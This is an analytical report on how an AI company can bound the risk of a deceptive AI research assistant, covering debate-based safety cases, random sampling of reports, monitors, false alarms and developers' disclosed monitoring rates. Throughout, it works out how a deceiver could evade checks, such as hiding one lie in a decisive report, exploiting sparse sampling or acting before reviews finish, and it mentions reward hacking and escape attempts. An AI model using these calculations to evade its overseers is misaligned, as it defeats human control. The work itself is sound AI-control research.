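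Even imperfect sorting is useful if it forces the assistant to break one large lie into many small ones. Suppose the assistant can no longer hide a decisive lie in a minor report but can get the same result with 30 small lies. The random sample in the example would catch at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. The assistant can avoid this only by finding a single report that looks minor but is decisive.

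The company can make such reports harder to exploit by sorting a second time, just before it releases a model. By then it knows more about which results the decision depends on, and it can check all of them, including those that looked minor months earlier. But it has to trace these results through its own records, because if the assistant lists the evidence behind the release, it can leave out the result that most needs checking.

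## Is a low average error rate enough?

Suppose the company has identified every report that could decide a release and checks each one in full. The assistant's other reports then form a low-stakes setting, because a small number of lies in them cannot do serious harm. A low average error rate may be enough there, if training can keep it low.

### Errors that retraining can correct

Christiano's formal version of the low-stakes setting describes an AI system that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the most harm that any one decision can do if the system behaves as intended afterwards. Let k be the delay before retraining, so that the system can learn from a decision only k decisions later. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its developers intend, to at most the order of:

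ρk√T

"The order of" means that the true limit may be a fixed multiple of this amount. If that multiple is 1, k is 10, and a bad decision wastes at most one hour of work, then the loss after 10,000 decisions is at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 hours, or six minutes per decision. After a million decisions, it is at most 10,000 hours, or 36 seconds per decision.

The average falls because the developer keeps retraining the system on the decisions it faces. The system may do badly at first on a new kind of task, but it then learns from those cases. The developer doesn't have to predict every difficult case in advance, because the early mistakes do little harm.

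If one decision can lose a million hours, the same formula gives a limit of a billion hours after 10,000 decisions. A series with a thousand such disasters would be within that limit. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ρk, the harm possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

There is also no proof that large neural networks can reach the goal. The standard proofs cover only convex problems, where training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Christiano expects networks to behave similarly in practice. He also warns that low stakes don't make a setting safe if people cannot understand what the system is doing, because things can still get worse in thousands of small steps.

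Retraining can correct only the errors that the training signal recognises. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for the rest. If training leaves the system wrong in a share e′ of cases, the loss is of the order of:

ρk√T + ρe′T

If e′ is 1 percent and the other values stay the same, the new term adds only 100 hours to the 1,000 after 10,000 decisions. The two terms are equal after a million decisions, and the new term is ten times the old one after 100 million. Further retraining with the same signal would not remove the new term.

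### A safety case built on an error rate

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages research by producing false papers.

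The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. A false answer should be harder to defend, because the opponent can point out what is wrong with it. The safety case makes four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to debate well, so that neither side could gain much by playing differently.
- An agent that debates this well is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
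- Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising above a limit ε.
- At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

These claims use ε for the share of outputs that are wrong. In this report, ε means the total risk that the company accepts, so we write the two error rates as e′ and e.

The fourth claim depends on Z, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage requires. A bad action might be faking data, setting up a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in the code. Z is the decisive number K for a single run. Buhl and colleagues propose using the error rate and the number of actions to calculate how likely Z bad actions are, but they don't give figures. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate e is 1 percent and Z is 30. The agent averages ten errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about 2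 in 10 million.

However, an average error rate doesn't guarantee that errors are independent. If each run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes 30 bad ones, an agent could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and take 30 bad actions in the third. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent, but it would sabotage a third of its runs. No agent with that average could sabotage a larger share, because by Markov's inequality the chance of at least Z errors in a run is at most the expected number of errors divided by Z, here 10/30.

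If the company knows only the average, it needs a much lower error rate. e must be at most 0.03 percent to keep the risk of sabotage in one run to 1 percent, and at most 0.0003 percent to keep the total risk over 100 runs to 1 percent. Continued training doesn't rule out a run with 30 errors, because the dangerous errors are the ones that the training signal misses.

Buhl and colleagues are more cautious about the effects of errors. They assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, because nobody can tell where the training signal fails. But this doesn't help if the calculation relies on overly optimistic assumptions about how errors cluster.

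### Where the safety case breaks down

The calculation also requires each run to be isolated. At ten errors per run, three runs produce 30 errors on average, so an agent that can build on its earlier errors may soon reach Z. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset. They also acknowledge that agents in separate runs use the same underlying system, so they might work towards the same end without communicating.

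Before using a paper, the company would hold several debates about questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, and would reject the paper if it failed any of them. Another weakness is that a paper could pass them all and still mislead by leaving out a failed test. Debating the agent's individual actions as well would reduce this danger but might not remove it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that debaters can disclose information they shouldn't while staying honest and within the rules.

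The evidence for the other claims is also incomplete. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but if all the judges share a bias, training would teach the agent to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

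In a high-stakes setting, the safety case fails even if training works as planned. When Z is 1, a single bad action is enough to cause disaster, and an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of error, is almost certain to take at least one. Retraining afterwards is too late, and learning from a supervisor also has limits when one mistake can be fatal. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to several candidate actions before the agent takes one. They expect this to help keep the error rate down, but not to solve the whole problem.

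One hope is that some important work, such as safety research by early advanced systems under careful conditions, will count as low-stakes. Whether it does depends on how the company uses the results. An agent confined to its data centre can still write the report that leads the company to release a dangerous model.

### One flaw in a long argument

A more basic problem with debate is also that a false argument can win if nobody can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with human judges and debaters, and called such arguments obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither debater knows which.

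A low average error rate is not enough when an argument depends on every step. If one of 1,000 steps is false, 99.9 percent of the steps are correct, but the argument does not support its conclusion. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 1 percent chance of finding the false one.

Barnes and Christiano give an example from mathematics. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime by choosing some number X and arguing that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without knowing where a factor lies. For a large enough number, finding that out is far harder than showing that a factor exists. The dishonest debater can then divide each range again, and the honest debater faces the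 same difficulty at every step.

In this example a judge might notice that the dishonest argument looks odd. The experiments with people were more worrying, because the debaters could build obfuscated arguments about every physics question they studied, and these looked much like honest ones. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when the debaters had written out less than half of each argument. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all are correct is 74 percent. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater say that each step is very probably right, and the other say that there is a mistake somewhere but fail to find it.

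### Estimates instead of a search

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that an honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. A debater called the prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A human judges the last claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

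Suppose the prover offers ten smaller claims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low. If the reward equals the size of the error, the prover gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator can therefore reject the main conclusion without finding the flaw, and the prover gains nothing on average by hiding it.

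The new rules also reject some honest arguments. If a conclusion needs all ten claims to be true, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, and the judge cannot distinguish such an honest argument from an obfuscated one. The prover therefore has to find an argument whose conclusion remains likely despite small doubts about its claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much these doubts can add up with a number, here called s. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most sx.

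Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most published papers support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting papers, or a sixth of all the papers, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so s is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, and s is 50.

Under these and other conditions, a well-trained prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but the conditions are demanding. With s = 4 and three levels of smaller claims, guaranteeing more than 95 percent correct answers requires the prover to be able to give a stable argument for all but about 1 in 25,600 questions. It must also know the answers to all the smaller claims, with equally rare exceptions. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the remaining wrong answers could be the ones that matter most. An earlier version of the paper had an error in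 its main theorem, which the researchers traced to the definition of stability and corrected.

Beth Barnes, who helped discover the problem of obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but doubted that it should change people's minds about the problem. In a comment on the paper, she wrote that the method doesn't solve the original examples because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate. A proof that needs every step is one such argument. Irving replied to another reader that the estimator must also have the prover's knowledge, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator has no defence against.

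This limits usefulness more than safety. If the company can reject every argument too fragile to check, it loses some true results but also avoids some false ones. The danger is that it will be tempted to accept a fragile argument for a result it wants when it has no better one.

### A guarantee for each claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the average guarantee with one that covers each claim. The prover again divides its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If the argument is too fragile, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, its opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters to the conclusion.

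In the example with two thirds of the papers, a prover that lies about the conclusion must also lie about at least a quarter of the papers it calls supportive. Checking one of those papers at random therefore finds a lie at least a quarter of the time, so a few checks are enough. If the prover instead calls 50 papers out of 99 supportive, it might lie about only one, so the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure.

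If the debate continues for several levels, the chance of reaching a lie shrinks with each level. With s = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. The company needs 293 independent debates to raise this probability to 99 percent. That is still far less work than checking all 970,299 final claims that result from 99 papers at each of three levels.

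These figures hold whatever strategy the prover chooses. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from requested verdicts. The number of checks grows quickly as arguments become more fragile. At s = 50, a three-level argument would need on the order of 125,000 checks.

This guarantee still assumes that the human judge is right about the final claim and that the smaller claims support the larger one. If the judge has the same blind spot each time, repeating the debate 293 times doesn't help.

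### What happens when models debate

Experiments have not yet shown that trained models behave as the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. The smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from training. But the models were small and the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments, so it is weak evidence of how stronger debaters would do.

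A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers.

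The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

The quality of the critic matters too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems without training them. In three pairs, a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In the other two, the critic had no measurable effect. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critic responded.

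The safety case would use AI models to simulate human judges, which may not be safe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference described in its title. A company would need to test the judge it plans to use rather than assume that results with people carry over.

None of these experiments measures the chance that a decisive lie gets through. Even with a critic, the Gemini model was wrong on about a quarter of the problems. Its average accuracy also doesn't show what it would do if it were trying to mislead the judge about one particular problem.

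### Assuming that the system is an adversary

Another kind of evaluation assumes that the system works against its overseers. The evaluators fix the amount of review at what the company can carry out. They then look for the system's strategy that would be worst for the company and estimate how much harm would go undetected under it.

The same average error rate and detection rate can produce very different risks of serious harm, depending on which reports are false. Suppose the assistant writes 5,000 reports a year, of which five (1 in 1,000) are false, and 100 of the 5,000 could each cause serious harm if false. The company's check has a 90 percent chance of catching each false report, independently of the others, and a catch only blocks that report. If the false reports are honest errors that fall at random, the chance that a harmful one gets through is about 1 percent. If the assistant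 puts all five among the 100 important reports, the chance is 41 percent.

An average gives little weight to rare decisions, which may be the ones a deceiver chooses. Worst-case evaluation avoids this problem. The company doesn't need to know whether its assistant is deceptive or how often it lies, because if the risk is acceptable under the least favourable strategy, it is acceptable under all the others.

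Finding that strategy is difficult. If the evaluators overlook it, their estimate will be too low, and a more capable system may find it. A mathematical proof such as the one by Li and colleagues covers every strategy, but only within a model of debate where the final judgments are correct. An evaluation can test the company's real reviewers, with their weaknesses, but only against strategies somebody has thought to try.

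Worst-case estimates can also be too pessimistic. An assistant may be honest, or too unreliable to carry out the worst strategy, and the company may then pay for review it doesn't need or give up useful work. For reports that can do little harm, the average error rate is usually a better guide to how much to check. But if a report could lead the company to release a dangerous model, the company needs to know how likely it is to miss a lie when the assistant has chosen that report to lie in.

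## Which oversight budgets bound total risk?

How much checking a company needs depends mainly on K, the number of undetected lies that would cause the harm. The easiest case is one in which a single catch ends the assistant's access before any harm occurs. As in the sampling example, the company then keeps the total risk at or below ε by checking at least this share of its reports:

f = (1 − ε^(1/K)) / d

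The table covers a wider range of K than that example did, with a detection rate of 0.9 and 5,000 reports a year.

| Lies needed (K) | Share to check for 1% total risk | Reports checked per year | Share to check for 0.1% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0% | 51 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 489 | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 3,344 | 83% |
| 2 | 100% | 5,000 | Impossible |
| 1 | Impossible | – | Impossible |

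When K is large, f is close to ln(1/ε)/(Kd), which is 4.6/(Kd) for a total risk of 1 percent. If the assistant needs ten times as many lies, the company needs only about a tenth as many checks. Reducing the accepted risk tenfold, to 0.1 percent, takes only about 50 percent more checks. When one lie is enough, though, checking every report still leaves a risk of 10 percent.

### Dividing a risk allowance

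The company needs far better checks if catching a lie blocks only that lie. Suppose one undetected lie is enough to cause harm and the assistant can try 100 times. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the company has to check all 100 reports with a detection rate of about 99.99 percent.

This divides the allowed risk, ε, equally among the reports, so each gets 0.01 percent. If the first catch ends the assistant's access, the company doesn't have to divide ε, because the assistant gets only one try. Each report can then have a miss rate of 1 percent. With independent reviewers who each miss 10 percent of lies, that takes two reviews per report, compared with four if the assistant can keep trying.

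The shares don't have to be equal, and the company can do better by leaving more of the risk in reports that take longer to review. Suppose 95 of the 100 reports take an hour to review, and the other five take 100 hours each because the reviewer has to repeat an experiment. Four reviews of every report take 2,380 hours and keep the total risk to 1 percent. Five reviews of each easy report and three of each hard one take 1,975 hours and keep the total risk to 0.6 percent.

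Dividing the allowance in advance also requires knowing how many reports there will be. At a constant risk of 0.01 percent per report, the first 100 reports use up the 1 percent allowance, and any constant risk eventually exhausts any allowance.

If the series has no planned end, the risk per decision has to keep falling. For example, the company could give year t a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the allowance: a half in the first year, a sixth in the second and a twelfth in the third. These shares never add up to more than the whole allowance. In the tenth year the company can use only 1/110 of it, so its checks have to miss only 1/55 as many lies as in the first. Two more independent reviews of each report would be enough, but reviewers who share a blind spot could never reduce the misses that far.

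### What false alarms cost

People can't read everything a large group of AI agents produces, so companies use automatic monitors to flag some of it for human review. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a million honest decisions lead to 10,000 reviews. If each review takes an hour, that is a year's work for about six people.

The number of reviews a company can afford therefore sets its false-alarm rate, which limits its detection rate. The table shows this for a million decisions and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, using the same normal distributions as before. It assumes that reviewers recognise every lie the monitor flags and that one catch ends the assistant's access.

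| Reviews of honest decisions | False-alarm rate | Share of lies caught | Smallest K with total risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 22% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 75% | 4 |

Without the monitor, reviewers would have to read about 215,000 randomly chosen decisions instead of 1,000 to get the same protection against 19 lies. But if the assistant tells an unfamiliar kind of lie and the monitor's AUROC drops to 0.75, those 1,000 reviews catch fewer than 2 percent of lies, and K would have to be about 280. This is a reason to spend part of the budget on random checks, which work equally well whatever score the monitor gives a report.

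Mistaken flags also create work after a decision, because users can appeal. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million user accounts, received 398,000 appeals (about 2,200 a day), and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures concern misuse by people, not lies by AI systems. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, because some wrongly banned users may never have appealed and the figures don't include the number of honest accounts.

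Reviewers with many flags to resolve may dismiss real problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening in the company's checks of training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models. By the spring, monitors were flagging faulty environments faster than people could filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A monitor's detection rate therefore overstates how many lies the company will catch.

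### Can a system need less supervision over time?

In the budgets above, a fixed K means the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Supervision would take much less work if the share of decisions that need it fell towards zero as the system learned.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies when this is possible. In each of T rounds, a learner faces a new case and either acts or asks a mentor to show it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. Total regret has to go to zero here, whereas in Christiano's low-stakes bound the average loss falls but the total can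 keep growing.

The learner never sees these probabilities, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor has shown the learner what to do in one case, doing the same in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two cases, where L is a constant.

Even so, a learner that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose there are a million rounds, the learner asks 1,000 questions, and L is 1. Each case is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges. The learner can't use the safe action in one section to infer the safe action in another.

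The learner has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. Over about 900,000 such rounds, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is around e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would always avoid it.

With a million sections, each wrong action would carry a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, so even a learner that was wrong every time would avoid catastrophe with a probability of at least (1 − 1/2,000,000)^1,000,000, or 61 percent. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer than rounds. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, a number between the two always exists for a long enough series, and the worst-case risk approaches 100 percent.

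The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn by standard methods. The learner then keeps a set of possible rules for what the mentor does and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a rule with high weight. It also asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the current case is too far from any case in which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take.

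Let r be the largest distance at which the learner acts without asking, and suppose v numbers describe each case. A mistake then adds a risk of at most Lr, and the method keeps the number of mistakes to about T × r^v. The extra risk over the whole series is at most the number of mistakes times the risk of each, or about L × T × r^(v + 1). Reducing r lowers this product but leads to more questions. With a suitable choice of r, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues get:

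regret ≈ T^(−1/(2v + 1))

questions ≈ T^((4v + 1)/(4v + 2))

As the number of rounds T grows, the regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero, but they can fall very slowly. If one number describes each case, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 after a million rounds, with questions in 10 percent of them. If each case takes ten numbers, the regret is 0.52 and the share is 72 percent. A research report would probably take far more than ten numbers to describe, and the factors left out of the formulas make the real guarantees weaker still.

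The guarantee also requires mistakes in familiar cases to be nearly harmless. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner cannot guarantee this even for some behaviour that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

Two later papers extend the model. One of them, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025), considers whether a safe system is also useful, since a system can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, like a robotic car that never moves. It proves that any method that guarantees safety in its sense, while asking the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, also earns nearly as much reward per round as the mentor. This holds even when some actions are irreversible.

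*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. A learner that always acts in the first round, however strange the case, can have an infinite expected loss. If every case is very unfamiliar, no method can learn safely when to act. The paper's method acts only in a trusted region of fairly familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows harm. If the cases come independently from one fixed distribution, the method's average loss per round goes to zero.

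The learner in all these models asks because it doesn't know what is safe. A deceptive research assistant knows that its report is false, so it has no reason to ask. If the company instead checks a randomly chosen share f of reports, a decisive lie gets through with probability 1 − fd, which approaches 100 percent as f falls towards zero.

The company could try to apply the theorem to its monitor, which would learn from experts which reports to accept and ask them about unfamiliar ones. One version of the theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the cases. But accepting a false report would then have to be almost harmless whenever it closely resembled a true one, and a decisive lie may differ from the truth by a single word. The theorem also compares the monitor only with the experts, so a lie they would accept does not count as a mistake. Nobody has shown that a company can safely check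 only a vanishing share of a deceiver's work.

### What extra review buys

Suppose the company can double its spending on review. The table compares ways to use the money in two cases that both start with a total risk of 10 percent. In the first, the assistant needs one lie in a decisive report, and the company already checks every decisive report once. In the second, the assistant needs 50 lies in minor reports, and the company checks a random 5 percent of minor reports. In both cases, a check initially has a 0.9 chance of detecting a lie, and one catch ends the assistant's access.

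| Use of the extra budget | One decisive lie | 50 minor lies |
|---|---|---|
| Check twice as many minor reports | 10% | 0.9% |
| Raise the detection rate to 0.95 | 5% | 8.8% |
| Add a second, independent reviewer to each check | 1% | 7.9% |
| Add a second reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's | 3.7% | 8.5% |
| Add a second reviewer who misses exactly the same lies | 10% | 10% |

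A second opinion helps most with decisive reports. For minor reports, the second reviewer should usually read something that nobody has checked. If the reviewers share a blind spot, however, the company needs a different kind of check, such as reading the computer logs instead of the text.

Even a sensible allocation of reviews can leave some deceptive plans much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose the company can do 1,000 reviews a year for 100 decisive reports and 4,900 minor ones. It uses 200 reviews to have two independent reviewers check each decisive report, and the other 800 to check a random sample of the minor reports. A single decisive lie then gets through 1 percent of the time, and a plan that needs 29 minor lies succeeds equally often. But a plan that needs only ten minor lies succeeds 20 percent of the time.

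The company can't close this gap by moving reviews from the decisive reports to the minor ones, since moving all 1,000 would still leave a risk of about 13 percent for ten minor lies. It can try to find the minor reports that would matter in such a plan and treat them as decisive, or change its rules so that the assistant would have to tell more lies.

### Delays and approvals

The audit formula assumes that the company responds to a lie at once. Suppose instead that the assistant can tell ten more lies before the company responds to one. If the assistant needs 50 lies to cause harm, the company has to catch one of the first 40, which means checking 12 percent of reports instead of 9.8 percent. If the assistant can tell all 50 lies before the company responds to the first, no amount of checking prevents the harm.

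The company can avoid this problem by waiting for the checks to finish before anyone acts on a report. This delays action but doesn't require more reviewers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before agents built on a new model could work more widely inside the company.

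An automatic check can work much faster. After its models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits actions that a machine can judge immediately, but a claim about an experiment may take days to check, so the company has to delay the decision that depends on it.

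A company can also raise K by requiring several approvals. Suppose it releases a model only after three safety tests, each with its own report, and the check on each report misses 10 percent of lies. If the assistant loses access once it is caught lying and misses are independent, the chance that three false reports all get through is 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent for one.

Requiring more approvals doesn't always force a deceiver to tell more lies. If all three tests use the same data, one lie about the data may falsify all the results. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a lie exists. The total risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 1.1 percent, about eleven times as high as with separate evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the report on the security blog rud.is, lists two-party approval for access to model weights among the company's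 controls. A rule like this is strongest if each person looks at the evidence separately, because a single lie can mislead them both if they read the same summary by the assistant.

Requiring more approvals also helps when a catch only blocks the lie. With 100 tries and an accepted total risk of 1 percent, each check can miss only about 0.01 percent of lies if one undetected lie is enough, but about 4 percent if the assistant needs ten. However, more approvals mean more false alarms for honest work. If each check wrongly flags 2 percent of honest reports, a release that needs three reports has a 5.9 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

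### What developers disclose

AI developers have begun to publish how much of their own agents' work they monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covers more than 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor usually receives the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool results. OpenAI says it sends the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

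Anthropic's monitoring rates vary with the type of work. According to rud.is's account of the August report, which covers the period up to mid-July, one monitor checks all the extended reasoning from common agent tools. Another checks 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.02 percent of miscellaneous traffic. A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by agents built on its leading models.

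Under the audit formula, a 25 percent sample with a detection rate of 0.9 keeps the total risk below 1 percent if the harm takes at least 19 bad actions and one catch stops the agent in time. With a 0.02 percent sample, the harm would have to take at least about 25,600 bad actions. The lower rate may be reasonable for traffic that can do little damage, and some actions go through more than one monitor.

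Anthropic argues in its August 2026 report that a model would have to reason about a harmful plan so much that monitors would have many chances to catch it, and would do so at least once.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this, partly because the warning signs may look like misbehaviour the company already detects and tolerates. If the company treats only one catch in ten as a reason to stop the model, the effective detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.09. A 25 percent sample then gives the same protection only against plans that need about 200 bad actions, up from 19.

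The August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted. Neither label gives a value for ε, so outsiders can't calculate how much monitoring the company would need to keep risk within the level it accepts.
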